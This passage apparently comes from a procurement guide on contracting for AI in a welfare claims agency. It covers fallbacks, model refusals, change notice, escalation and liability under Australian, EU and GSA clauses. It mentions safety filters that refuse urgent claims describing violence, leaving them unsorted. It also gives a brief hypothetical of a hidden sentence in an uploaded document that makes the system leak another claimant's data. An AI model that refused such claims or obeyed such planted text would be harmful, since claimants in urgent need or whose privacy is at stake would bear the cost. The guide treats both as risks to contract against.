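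The manual fallback in paragraph 3 needs people as well as a queue. Sorting a full day's claims by hand at five minutes each would take about 37 assessors. Few agencies have that many to spare, so most will need a plan for short halts that needs fewer people. The claim form could have a box for people who can't pay for food or rent, and during a halt assessors could sort those claims first. If 5% of claimants tick the box, two assessors could sort their claims each day. The other claims would have to wait, so the agency should decide in advance how many days they can wait.

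A drill shows whether these arrangements work before the agency needs them in an emergency. About 560 claims arrive in four hours, enough to keep 12 assessors busy throughout. The first drill might well reveal that the stop control needs a password nobody has, or that the queue displays only 100 claims at a time.

The agency can also use the override record to check its reviewers. If the monthly accuracy sample shows that 2% of labels are wrong, but assessors override only 0.5% of all labels, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors. Without the sample, the agency could mistake the low override rate for a sign that the system is accurate.

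Suppliers may object to paragraph 6 because an agency could stop checking claims and leave the supplier to bear the consequences. The agency could answer this objection by promising that assessors will check a fixed number of claims each month. The agency gives up little under paragraph 7, because the accuracy term still reduces what it pays the supplier if the system is inaccurate.

### When the supplier or its model refuses

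GSA's March draft would have given the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output or an analysis because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies".

GSA added that this didn't require anyone to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A supplier would therefore have had to switch off filters and usage rules that it controlled, but refusals that the developer had trained into the model could arguably have stayed. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because the user sees the same refusal either way.

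GSA dropped the bar on refusals in its June draft. Crowell & Moring explains that the revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. Refusals could still have caused problems under the draft's neutrality rules. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to check how their systems handle politically sensitive questions and to document cases where a model declines a query relevant to the government's work.

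Most refusals at the claims agency would be less political. A safety filter might block a claim because it describes domestic violence or thoughts of suicide. The claim would then go unsorted, although it is probably one of the most urgent that day. The contract should require the system to send every refused claim straight to an assessor and to report the number of refusals.

The developer could also object to the whole use, for instance by changing its policy to exclude welfare decisions. Clause 4.4 of the Australian template stops a supplier from imposing such a policy through a click-through screen, but the developer can still cut off the supplier's access. An agency should therefore list its intended uses in the contract, have the supplier confirm that the developer's terms allow them, and ask for several months' notice if that changes. The manual fallback would also help, but only for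 a short time.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

A dispute over refusals reached two courts in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

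Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the department's head, demanded that Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" term by 27 February, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, and GSA published its draft clause with the bar on refusals. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft in the aftermath of the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

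Both sides have a reasonable case. The department can argue that laws and elected officials should set the limits on military action, and that it can't plan an operation if a supplier might object halfway through. Anthropic can argue that a company may choose what it sells, and that the law doesn't yet cover everything AI makes possible.

The courts had to decide only whether the government could label Anthropic a risk after it refused. Two courts ruled because the department had used two separate legal powers. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her order left the department free to stop using Claude and pick another provider, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

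On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

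The designation that the appeals court upheld also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department. A small supplier that built its product on Claude could therefore have to replace the model within months because of a disagreement it had no part in.

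## Controlling changes to the model

A dispute like Anthropic's is an unusual reason to replace a model. More often the developer has released a better version or is about to retire an old one, or the supplier wants to cut its costs. Whatever the reason, replacing the model can make the agency's test results out of date, because the system it tested is no longer the one sorting its claims.

### How a system can pass its tests and then fail

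The claims system could change in several ways:

- The supplier switches to a new model. It wrote its instructions for the old one, and the new one may interpret them differently.
- The supplier or the developer retrains the model on newer data. The model may get better at common claims and worse at rare ones.
- The supplier tunes the system, for example by raising the score a claim needs before it counts as urgent.
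- The supplier rewrites the instructions that go to the model with each claim.
- The developer tightens a safety filter, and the model stops processing claims that describe violence.
- The supplier hires a new subcontractor to turn paper forms into text. The model stays the same, but the text it receives contains more mistakes.

For an AI agent, new tools and permissions are changes too.

Some harmful changes look like improvements. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 monthly claims are urgent. The system misses 30 of them and wrongly labels 970 routine claims as urgent, which makes 1,000 errors. Assessors complain about the false alarms, so the supplier raises the score a claim needs to be labelled urgent. False alarms fall to 450, but missed urgent claims rise to 150. Total errors fall to 600, so accuracy rises from 99% to 99.4%, even though five times as many people in urgent need are waiting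 in the wrong queue.

The supplier could truthfully call this an accuracy improvement. The agency would quickly discover the problem if it repeated its separate test on 500 urgent claims, because the system would miss about 75 and the limit is 25.

### Notice, approval, testing and exit

A buyer can ask for notice of a change, the right to approve it, a chance to test it and a way out if it goes badly. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide*, a US think tank's advice to criminal justice agencies, recommends all four for every AI system, including low-risk ones. In memorandum M-25-22, the US budget office directs agencies to seek notice before vendors add new AI features or components, but lets each agency decide how much notice to require.

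| Text | Notice before a change | Approval | Testing | Exit or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian template | 90 days | Only if the model would no longer meet agreed requirements | Repeat acceptance tests | Cure plan, then termination |
| GSA March draft | 30 days for some changes | None | 30 or 15 days' access to a successor model | Suspension until the contractor fixes the problem |
| EU high-risk clauses | None | None | New assessment by the supplier after a substantial modification | Default if the supplier doesn't fix defects found in an audit |
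| Council on Criminal Justice | Yes, with no set period | Right to refuse updates that change the risk profile | Re-validation after updates | Termination for convenience, poor performance or rights concerns |

The right to refuse an update is the strongest of these on paper, but a supplier may run one version for all its customers, and it can't keep an old version running once the developer has withdrawn it. Refusing the update would then mean leaving the contract, so the agency needs an alternative service.

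### Ninety days' notice in the Australian template

Clause 32.5 of the Digital Transformation Agency's template calls any enhancement, tuning, retraining, upgrade or error correction a "Continuous Modification". At least 90 days before one takes effect, the supplier must tell the buyer the date, what the modification involves and how it may affect performance. The system must then pass the same acceptance tests as the original.

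Ninety days is just long enough for the default tests, since a 45-day live test and 20 business days to announce the result take about 73 days. But the clause sets no deadline for the supplier to provide the new version, so a supplier could send a description on day 1 and the software on day 80. Acceptance testing is also optional in the template, and an agency that left it out of the contract has no tests to repeat.

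Including error corrections causes a worse problem. Suppose a bug makes the system ignore the second page of every letter. Clause 32.3 requires the supplier to fix a fault within five business days by default, but clause 32.5, read literally, prevents the fix from taking effect for 90 days. The order of precedence doesn't resolve the conflict, because both are numbered clauses. A court would probably allow the repair, but the contract has no exception for urgent fixes, and a supplier shouldn't have to guess whether it can close a security hole immediately.

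The buyer's exit right is narrow. The buyer can demand a cure plan if the change has "materially diminished or reduced the functionality" of the service or made it unfit for purpose, but a supplier could argue that a system with twice as many errors still has all its functions. If the supplier doesn't fix the problem, the buyer may terminate under clause 19.1.2, part of the clause on termination for convenience. Buyers often have to compensate a supplier when they end a contract for convenience, so the buyer should state that it owes nothing if it leaves because of the supplier's own change.

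### Approving the underlying model

Clause 38.2 of the template also limits the supplier to models that the Statement of Requirement names or that the buyer has approved in writing. The supplier must ask for the buyer's approval before making any change that would take the model outside the agreed requirements, which include its country of origin, its ownership and the location of the data.

Those requirements concern where a model comes from, and a retuned model can have the same owner, country and servers but make twice as many mistakes. The agency can extend its approval right by adding the exact model version and the accuracy limits to the Statement of Requirement. If the agency specifies only "a large language model", the supplier can switch models without approval, as long as the new one meets the other requirements.

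The clause also contains drafting errors. In the version for off-the-shelf systems, the buyer's powers to approve a request, or to terminate after refusing one, apply to requests "under clause 44.3.1.b or clause 44.3.3". Both are clauses for bespoke and supplier-configured systems, which a buyer of an off-the-shelf system is supposed to delete. The supplier would still need written approval for a new model, and a court would probably correct an obvious mistake. But an agency that refused a model and tried to terminate might first have to argue that the clause numbers are wrong.

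The references should be to clauses 38.2.1.b and 38.2.3. Clause 38.2.1.b refers to a request under clause 38.2.4, which should be 38.2.3. The errors are in Version 1, and the Digital Transformation Agency appears not to have published a later version, so buyers have to make these corrections themselves.

### GSA's notice periods and trial access

GSA's March draft focused on letting the government try a new model before losing the old one. It required the contractor to use "reasonable effort" to provide access to both for at least 30 days before replacing a major version, or 15 days before replacing a minor one. The draft didn't define "major" or "minor", so a developer's choice of version number could have halved the trial period.

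Two other paragraphs required 30 days' notice. One covered planned material changes to what the contractor had disclosed about which AI systems it used and whether it had modified them to comply with certain outside rules. The other covered new service providers and material changes to existing ones. Replacing the claims model would probably have required notice, but retuning it probably wouldn't have.

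The contractor had to report any change that made the system worse within seven days of identifying the change. The report had to explain the purpose of the change, how the contractor had evaluated it and any new limitations or trade-offs. These details would be useful, but they could arrive after the change had caused harm. If a change doubled the claims system's error rate from 1% to 2%, the system would make about 230 extra errors in those seven days, and more if the contractor was slow to identify the problem. The contractor might also argue that it didn't have to report the change to the urgency score, because overall performance had improved.

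GSA kept most of this in June. According to Pullin and colleagues, contractors still had to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, including new or replacement models and service providers. The seven-day notice also remained, but contractors had to report "as soon as practicable" if a change was unplanned or resulted from a security emergency. The law firm PilieroMazza notes that GSA also kept the trial periods of 30 and 15 days. The parties to an order could no longer agree different terms between themselves, because the contracting officer now had to authorize any adjustment in writing.

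Will reports that the final clause requires notice within seven calendar days of a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or degrades performance or truthfulness. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the clause also combines notice with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer. Zava recommends the same structure to private companies renewing their contracts, because notice that a model will be withdrawn doesn't let the customer evaluate its replacement.

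This seems right for public agencies too. The claims agency would learn more from 30 days with the new model than from 90 days with only a description of it. It already has a test set with known answers, so it can run the set through the new model in about a day and use the next few weeks to compare the old and new models on live claims.

### Substantial modification in the EU clauses

Under the European Commission's high-risk clauses, the supplier's duties depend on whether a change is a "Substantial Modification". This is a change after delivery that the supplier did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the clauses or alters its intended purpose. The assessment is the supplier's own check that the system meets the requirements.

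After a substantial modification, the supplier must carry out a new conformity assessment (article 11.2) and update the technical documentation and instructions for use (article 4.4). The buyer may audit the supplier (article 20.5) but must pay for any auditor it hires. It must also pay the supplier a reasonable fee to cover the supplier's costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. None of these articles requires the supplier to warn the buyer before making a substantial modification.

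A supplier can avoid the new assessment by describing planned changes in its initial one. If the initial assessment describes retraining every three months, the retraining isn't a substantial modification, even if it makes the system less accurate. The supplier would still have to keep the system's accuracy "appropriate", but the agency might have to discover the decline itself. Annex D requires the instructions for use to list changes the supplier has already planned, which is the closest these clauses come to requiring advance notice. An agency should ask for the date of each change on that list.

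Article 11.2 also applies only when the system is modified "by the Supplier". If the developer retrains the model, the supplier could argue that it has modified nothing. The Australian notice clause has a similar weakness, because it describes modifications that "the Seller" makes.

An EU agency that retunes a high-risk system itself should take legal advice first. Under article 25 of the AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies such a system can become its provider and take on the provider's legal duties.

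### When the developer retires the model

Developers set their own schedules for retiring models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. These policies change, so the agency should ask the supplier for the developer's current policy before signing.

Developers now release new models quickly. One that released a model every two weeks, for example, would release about six during a 90-day notice period. A release doesn't force anyone to switch, but developers rarely keep old models available indefinitely, so the model an agency accepts at the start of a three-year contract may well be withdrawn before it ends.

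Suppose the developer announces on 1 March that it will switch off the claims model on 30 April, 60 days later. The supplier tells the agency the same day. Under clause 32.5, the replacement can't take effect until 30 May, so the supplier has no model it is permitted to use for the 30 days after the old one is switched off.

If the supplier obeys the notice clause, about 100,000 claims will arrive with no system to sort them, and the agency would need about 50 full-time officials to sort them by hand. If the supplier switches to the new model on 30 April, it breaches the contract. Presumably the supplier will switch and the agency will be relieved. The agency could claim damages for the short notice, but it will have lost very little if the new model works well. If the model works badly, the agency will have had less time to find out, and its default acceptance test takes longer than 60 days.

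Requiring the supplier to obtain 90 days' notice from the developer would close the gap, but a small supplier may not be able to get it. A more realistic contract would require the supplier to pass on a retirement notice within a day or two and offer a replacement soon afterwards. Zava also recommends a "warm fallback", an alternative that is ready to take over. For the claims system, this could be a second developer's model that has already passed the agency's tests. The fallback would probably raise the price, but it would also help if the developer cut off the supplier over a dispute.

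### Pinning a version and fixing it quickly

Version pinning means staying on one version of a model until somebody deliberately changes it. The agency then knows that the version it tested is the one in use, and it can investigate an old mistake by running the same claim through the model again.

Pinning the model doesn't stop the supplier from changing its instructions, filters or subcontractors, so the contract has to cover those separately. Pinning also works only as long as the developer offers that version. A supplier can avoid this limit by spending the whole contract running its own copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download. The supplier would then have to deal with any security problems itself.

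A system can become less accurate even if its model never changes. For instance, if the government introduces a new disability payment, a model trained before then may not recognise claims for it.

Security is the strongest reason not to freeze everything. Suppose a researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in an uploaded document can make the system reveal another claimant's details. During a 90-day notice period, the agency would receive about 300,000 more claims, any of which could contain such a sentence. If the supplier instead rushed out a fix that doubled the error rate, and the agency discovered this through testing two days later, the system would make about 70 extra errors in that time, so the agency should accept the rushed fix.

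A supplier might call every change urgent. A contract can prevent this by defining urgency narrowly and requiring a test immediately after each urgent change.

The buyer may also want the right to go back to an earlier version. Optional clause 47.1 of the Australian template requires the supplier to keep a set number of earlier versions, log the main differences between them and restore one on request. It appears only in the clauses for bespoke and supplier-configured systems, so a buyer of an off-the-shelf system would have to copy it into their contract. The supplier can't restore a model that its developer has switched off, and rolling back a security fix brings back the vulnerability.

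### A two-speed clause for the claims system

The following term could go in Item 10 of a contract based on the Australian template. It requires long notice for planned changes and allows urgent changes immediately.

1. A Change is anything that could alter how the AI System sorts a claim, whoever makes it. This includes replacing, retraining or tuning the model, altering its instructions or filters, and using a new company to process claims.
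2. The Seller must use the model version named in the Statement of Requirement until a Change takes effect under this term.
3. The Seller must give 90 days' notice of a Change, or any shorter notice that the Buyer accepts in writing. The Buyer must have access to the old and new versions together for at least 30 days. The Change may take effect only after the new version passes the Buyer's test set.
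4. If the model developer announces that it will retire the model in less than 90 days, the Seller must tell the Buyer within two Business Days and provide a replacement for testing within 15 days of the announcement. The rest of paragraph 3 applies, except for the 90 days' notice.
5. The Seller may make an urgent Change without notice if this is necessary to close a security vulnerability or stop serious harm to claimants. The Change must go no further than necessary and must not replace the model. The Seller must phone the Buyer's duty officer within four hours and describe the Change in writing within 24 hours. The Buyer will run its test set within two Business Days.
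6. For 30 days after a Change, the Seller must restore the previous version within four hours if the Buyer asks, unless the model developer has withdrawn it or restoring it would reopen a security vulnerability.
7. If the AI System fails the test set after a Change and the Seller does not correct this within 20 Business Days, the Buyer may terminate the Contract without compensating the Seller.
8. This term replaces clause 32.5. For urgent Changes, it also replaces the acceptance tests in clauses 32.3 and 32.4.

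Under paragraph 4, the supplier in the retirement example would have to provide a replacement by 16 March. The 30 days of access would end on 15 April, leaving 15 days to fix any problems before the old model was retired. If no replacement had passed by 15 April, the agency would have to choose between sorting by hand and agreeing to use a weaker model temporarily with more checks. A contract can't remove that choice, but paragraph 4 would give the agency two weeks to make it.

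Paragraph 3 allows shorter notice for small improvements and ordinary repairs. If the supplier fixes the bug that hides second pages, for example, the agency can test and approve the fix the same week.

The words "whoever makes it" in paragraph 1 include changes made by the developer, but the supplier can't announce a change it doesn't know about. The agency can check for unannounced changes by running the same 200 test claims every week. A language model may label a few claims differently each time, but if 20 labels change, the agency should ask the supplier why.

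Suppliers will probably object most to running two versions for one customer. The Open Contracting Partnership's warning about unrealistic demands applies here, because a supplier with hundreds of customers on a shared system may refuse to do it for A$1 million a year. The agency could then offer to cut the notice period to 30 days, provided it has access to the new version throughout. It should still insist on the test, because without it the agency would find out whether the new model works by using it on real claims.

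## Escalating a problem after it is reported

Suppose the supplier reports that the claims system has started to sort 2% of claims wrongly. Somebody has to judge how serious the problem is, save the evidence, get the system repaired and decide whether to keep using it. Somebody also has to find the affected claimants and correct their cases, which is the step these contracts cover least.

### Severity levels and contacts

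Clause 32.2 of the template on Australia's BuyICT website requires the supplier to escalate its response automatically based on the severity of the fault, its impact on the buyer's operations, how long it has gone unresolved and any request from the buyer. The right to request escalation is probably the most useful part, because the buyer doesn't have to prove the problem is serious.

The clause doesn't define severity levels or name the people who should take over. It measures elapsed time partly against "the Seller's normal practice". Software companies often rank problems by how much of the service is down, so poor sorting by a system that otherwise runs normally could rank near the bottom. The European Commission's high-risk clauses and GSA's March draft have no severity levels either.

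Some US state and local agencies cover escalation in their own plans. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template manual for agencies, covers both purchasing and incident response. Under the coalition's incident response plan, which the City of San José publishes, an agency sets up a response team before anything goes wrong, with assigned roles, a checklist and a contact list. The team can take whatever steps it thinks necessary to contain an incident. The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's data governance office (ODGA) suggests hourly updates to management for the most critical problems. The office's *AI Incident Response Plan Form* has spaces for the severity level, the number of people affected and the system version.

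These plans direct only the agency's staff, so the contract has to require the supplier's engineers to answer calls at night and on weekends, and it has to use the same severity levels as the plan. This applies whether the contract is based on the coalition's vendor agreement or on the British clauses from the Society for Computers and Law.

### Logs and other evidence

The agency's files usually show which label each claim received, but the supplier's logs may be the only record of the model version and the instructions and text it was given.

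| Text | Records the supplier must keep | Period | Buyer's access | When the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses (article 5) | Automatic logs under its control | Whole contract | Real-time access is optional | Supplier hands over the logs |
| Australian template, off-the-shelf (clause 40.8) | Automatic logs, including decisions and outputs | Whole contract | At all times | No specific rule for logs |
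| GSA March draft | Logs and other material relevant to a security incident involving government data | At least 90 days from the incident | Tools to record processing and export data | Supplier deletes government data, including logs, unless told otherwise |

GSA's June draft kept the 90-day minimum, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). In the March draft, the period runs from the incident, not from its discovery. In the Medicare case, 90 days from the breach would have ended on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability. The rule probably wouldn't apply to wrongly sorted claims, because they aren't security incidents.

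Incomplete logs are a bigger problem when errors are found late. Suppose that in January the supplier starts sending 4% of claims through a new scanning service, which drops the second page of every letter. The system sorts half of these claims, 2,000 a month, wrongly. The agency doesn't check a monthly sample, and nobody notices for ten months. By then the system has sorted a million claims, including 40,000 scanned by the new service, and 20,000 of those have the wrong label.

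If the agency can tell from the logs which claims went through the new service, it can recheck all 40,000 in about 3,300 hours, or a month's work for 20 officials. If the logs go back only 90 days, it can identify about 12,000 of them. To find the other 28,000, it might have to recheck all 700,000 claims from the first seven months, which would take 350 officials a month. Few agencies would do this, so thousands of people might never learn that the system had put their claims in the wrong queue.

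Keeping everything is also risky, because the claims contain sensitive details and a larger archive makes a leak worse. The agency already holds the original claims, so a long-term log needs only the claim number, the label, the time and the versions of the model, instructions and other software. The agency should ask for a copy of this log every month, so that it still has the evidence if the supplier goes bankrupt or deletes its own copy when the contract ends.

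### Cure plans

A cure plan is the supplier's written plan to fix a failure and its causes by a set date. Under clause 34 of the Australian template, the buyer can demand one after a Service Level Failure or a Security Incident, if the supplier may have breached the contract, or if the supplier's performance is "unsatisfactory". An agency that left an accuracy figure out of its contract could therefore demand a plan for the 2,000 wrongly sorted claims. An AI Incident isn't a listed trigger, so a careful drafter would add it.

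The supplier has five days to deliver the plan, which must explain the root cause and all underlying causes, the repair, any temporary workaround, the risks and the time needed. The buyer can accept the plan or send it back, in which case the supplier has five business days to revise it. The plan isn't complete until the buyer confirms completion in writing.

Five days may be too short for a supplier to find out why a language model has got worse, and a supplier under pressure might guess. The buyer would do better to accept an interim plan in which the supplier says the cause is unknown, and to set a later date for the explanation.

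Clause 34 doesn't limit how many times the plan can be revised or how long the repair can take. If the errors continue, each extra week adds about 470 wrong labels. The plan also has to prevent the problem from happening again, but it doesn't have to identify the claims already affected. The agency can ask for a list of those claims while the supplier carries out the plan, because the supplier must provide information the agency reasonably requests.

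If the supplier misses the repair deadline, the template also lets the buyer hire someone else to fix the Fault and recover the reasonable cost from the supplier. This is of little use for a cloud system, because another company can't repair a model on the supplier's servers.

### Corrective action and audits in the EU clauses

Article 13 of the European Commission's clauses requires immediate corrective action but does not require a written plan or an explanation of the cause. If the supplier does too little, the buyer's main recourse is an audit under article 20. The supplier must provide information, make its staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. The buyer then writes a report and sets a reasonable deadline for fixing the defects.

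A supplier that misses the deadline is "in default by operation of law", so the buyer shouldn't need to send another formal notice before it seeks a remedy. The main agreement and national law determine whether the buyer can claim damages or terminate the contract. It can also publish the audit's conclusions, which might worry a supplier with other public customers more than a small financial penalty would.

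The buyer can audit the supplier once per calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification. An agency that used its annual audit in February and learned of errors in May might have to wait until January for another. It could still demand information, but only an audit report starts the deadline that leads to default. Agencies should add a contractual right to audit the supplier after any serious problem.

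Article 20 also has a drafting flaw. It requires the supplier to fix defects if the supplier breaches its obligations "under this article", which is about audits. On a literal reading, a supplier that cooperated with the auditors but sorted claims badly wouldn't have to fix anything. A court would probably read the duty more broadly, because the audit report covers obligations under the whole agreement. Replacing "this article" with "the Agreement" would remove the doubt.

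American investigators would have had less access under GSA's drafts. The March draft entitled the government to existing documentation on request, and the June draft expressly let contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring. These limits would have little effect on an investigation of the scanning fault, because an investigator can find a missing page without seeing the model's weights, but they could hinder one if the model itself had become worse at recognising urgent claims.

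### Suspension and termination

If the repair fails, a senior official has to decide whether the agency should keep using the system. GSA's drafts let the government suspend use until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed the performance issues. The final clause lets it suspend use "at any time", according to Will. An official can therefore suspend use on a suspicion, but that sentence of the clause no longer includes a condition the contractor can meet to end the suspension.

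The GSA March draft has no rule on payment during a suspension. If the claims agency had to keep paying, it would spend about A$250,000 during a three-month suspension on a system it wasn't using. But if payment stopped in the first hour, the supplier would have a reason to resist every suspension. A reasonable compromise would be to stop payment after ten business days if the supplier caused the problem.

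GSA's June draft added protections for contractors accused of breaching the "unbiased AI principles", which included truthfulness. Crowell & Moring explains that the contractor would owe decommissioning costs (those of shutting the system down) only if it failed to fix the problem after specific written notice and the government then terminated the contract for cause. The government also had to explain the basis for its accusation. The final clause caps decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, according to Will.

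*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the final clause also requires the contractor to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. A contracting officer considering termination may therefore already have the contractor's written account of the violation.

In the Australian template, clause 34 preserves the buyer's other termination rights but doesn't give the buyer a right to terminate over a failed cure plan. The agency should add that right. Even with it, termination is a weak threat if the agency has no replacement, because the agency would have to sort the claims by hand, and the supplier knows this. The agency should also be able to require the supplier to continue for up to six months after a termination notice, while the agency finds another system.

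### What affected people can ask for

None of the Australian, EU or GSA texts requires anyone to tell claimants about an error or correct a decision. Claimants aren't parties to the contract, so they usually couldn't enforce such a duty. A contract can still make the supplier help the agency.

Article 14 of the EU clauses, which is optional, requires the supplier to help the agency give affected people a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role. The supplier must also provide the information needed to explain a particular output, and the agency may share that information with them. An optional paragraph in the Australian template (39.3) gives the buyer information about the logic behind an individual output, but doesn't expressly allow the buyer to pass it on. Optional clause 31.3 lets the buyer obtain documents from the supplier when somebody makes a freedom of information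 request.

An EU agency would be unwise to delete article 14 from its contract. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system to make certain significant decisions about them. Without article 14, the agency could owe claimants an explanation that only its supplier can provide. The right probably won't help much until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, which is partway through a three-year contract signed now.

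Public law provides most of the other remedies:

- In the EU, people can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data, and have extra rights when a computer alone makes a significant decision. The EU's highest court held in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. An agency whose assessors almost always follow the system's labels should therefore take legal advice.
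- In Australia, people can ask for an internal review of a social security decision and then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make using personal information. This won't tell individual claimants that the system got their case wrong.
- In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. The federal budget office's memorandum M-25-21 also directs federal agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when they use high-impact AI.

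These remedies mostly apply to decisions, and a wrong label often doesn't count as a decision. If an urgent claim is wrongly labelled routine and waits three weeks in the routine queue, the family may still receive the right payment and so have no decision to appeal. The family can complain to an ombudsman, who can usually recommend a remedy but not order one.

Remedies also depend on people learning about the error in time. In Australia, someone who requests a review of a social security decision more than 13 weeks after being notified of it generally gets back pay only from the date of the request. If the scanning fault led to a wrong decision in January and the claimant learned of the fault ten months later, the request would be about 30 weeks late. The agency can reopen decisions itself, but it should check how far back the law allows it to pay.

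Virginia ODGA's playbook has a better rule on notice. If AI produces inaccurate personal information that affects decisions, the agency should tell the affected people within 48 hours. The notice should explain in plain language what happened, what the agency is doing, what rights they have and whom to contact. The agency can meet that deadline only if it knows whom to notify, which is another reason to keep good logs.

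### An escalation ladder for the claims system

The escalation ladder below could go in Item 10 of a contract based on the Australian template, with a contact list that gives names and phone numbers instead of job titles.

| Level | Example | Supplier's response | Who decides at the agency | What they can order | When it goes higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | A leak of claimants' files, or errors that leave people unable to buy food | Engineer on the phone within one hour, day or night, then updates every four hours | Duty officer | Stop the system and sort by hand | To the head of benefits immediately, and to both chief executives after 24 hours |
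| 2. Serious | The system misses an accuracy limit | Joint call within one business day, cure plan within five days | Head of benefits | Stop the system for one group of claims, add checks, accept or reject the plan | To both chief executives after 20 business days without a cure |
| 3. Moderate | A repeated fault that affects a few claims | Repair within five business days | Contract manager | Order a repair or more information | To the head of benefits if the repair is late or the fault affects 500 claims |
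| 4. Minor | Isolated wrong labels | Monthly list | Assessors' team leader | Correct the labels | To the contract manager if the same mistake happens ten times in a month |

The following rules would accompany it.

1. The Buyer sets the level and may change it at any time. The Seller may object, but must respond at the Buyer's level in the meantime.
2. The Seller must preserve all evidence about a level 1 or 2 problem until the Buyer closes it. The Seller must also give the Buyer a monthly log showing each claim's number, label and time of sorting, and the versions of all software that processed it.
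3. A Cure Plan must list every claim that the problem may have affected. If the cause is unknown, the Seller must explain it within 20 Business Days.
4. The Buyer may audit the Seller after any level 1 or 2 problem.
5. If the Seller has not cured a level 1 or 2 problem within 20 Business Days, the Buyer's chief executive may suspend use of the AI System or terminate the Contract. The Seller must continue the service for up to six months after a termination notice if the Buyer asks.
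6. Only the Buyer's head of reviews may close a level 1 or 2 problem, after the AI System has passed the Buyer's test set, assessors have rechecked the affected claims and the Buyer has written to the claimants whose claims were wrong.

Suppliers may worry that an agency will call every problem critical, so the agency could agree to pay for a night call-out if the problem turns out to be level 3 or 4. The head of reviews closes serious problems, rather than the head of benefits, who depends on the system to meet payment targets and might be tempted to close them too early.

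With this ladder and a monthly sample, the agency would probably have found the scanning fault after one month. The sample of 2,000 claims would contain about 40 errors, over the limit of 30, so the problem would start at level 2. The log would show that the errors came from the new scanning service. The head of benefits could assign two assessors to sort that service's claims by hand, about 130 a day, while the supplier went back to the old service. Two officials could recheck the 4,000 affected claims in a month, and the agency would write to about 2,000 people instead of 20,000.

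## Allocating liability for wrong outputs

After ten months, the scanning fault has left the claims agency with 20,000 wrong labels. Suppose each one led to a wrong decision that costs the agency an average of A$1,500 in staff time, legal advice, overpayments it can't get back and compensation. The total is A$30 million, ten times what the agency pays for the system over three years. This excludes back payments to people whose benefits the agency underpaid, because it owed them that money anyway.

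### From a wrong output to a payment

Whether the supplier pays any of this depends on a series of questions:

1. Did the supplier break a promise in the contract, or was it negligent?
2. Did that failure cause the loss?
3. Does the contract exclude this type of loss?
4. Was the buyer partly at fault?
5. Does the liability cap apply, or does a carve-out lift it?
6. Does the supplier have the money?

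A supplier that did nothing wrong usually owes nothing, however much harm the system's errors caused. The parties can change this by agreeing an indemnity that covers wrong outputs whether or not anybody was careless. Most indemnities are narrower, and many are subject to the liability cap.

### The Australian cap and its carve-outs

Clause 12.1 of the Australian template excludes liability for damage to reputation, lost profits, financing costs and punitive damages. Unlike many commercial contracts, it doesn't exclude "indirect" or "consequential" loss, so the agency can try to recover what it spends on rechecking claims and compensating people.

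The clause then caps each party's liability to the other at the amount in Item 33. If the parties leave Item 33 blank, the cap is three times the total price, which is A$9 million for the claims system. This is one of the few blanks in the template that favour the buyer. A supplier that notices it will probably ask for a lower figure, such as one year's fees.

The cap and the exclusions don't apply to liability for:

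- personal injury, including sickness and death
- loss of tangible property, or damage to it
- copyright, patent and other intellectual property claims
- failure to meet a duty about confidentiality, security, data or privacy
- breach of any statute, or a wilfully wrong act.

Wrong outputs aren't on the list, so the agency has to fit its loss into one of these categories.

The indemnity in clause 12.3 covers costs arising from the supplier's breach of contract or from its unlawful or negligent acts. It covers legal costs and agency staff time spent on the problem, but not any loss above the cap.

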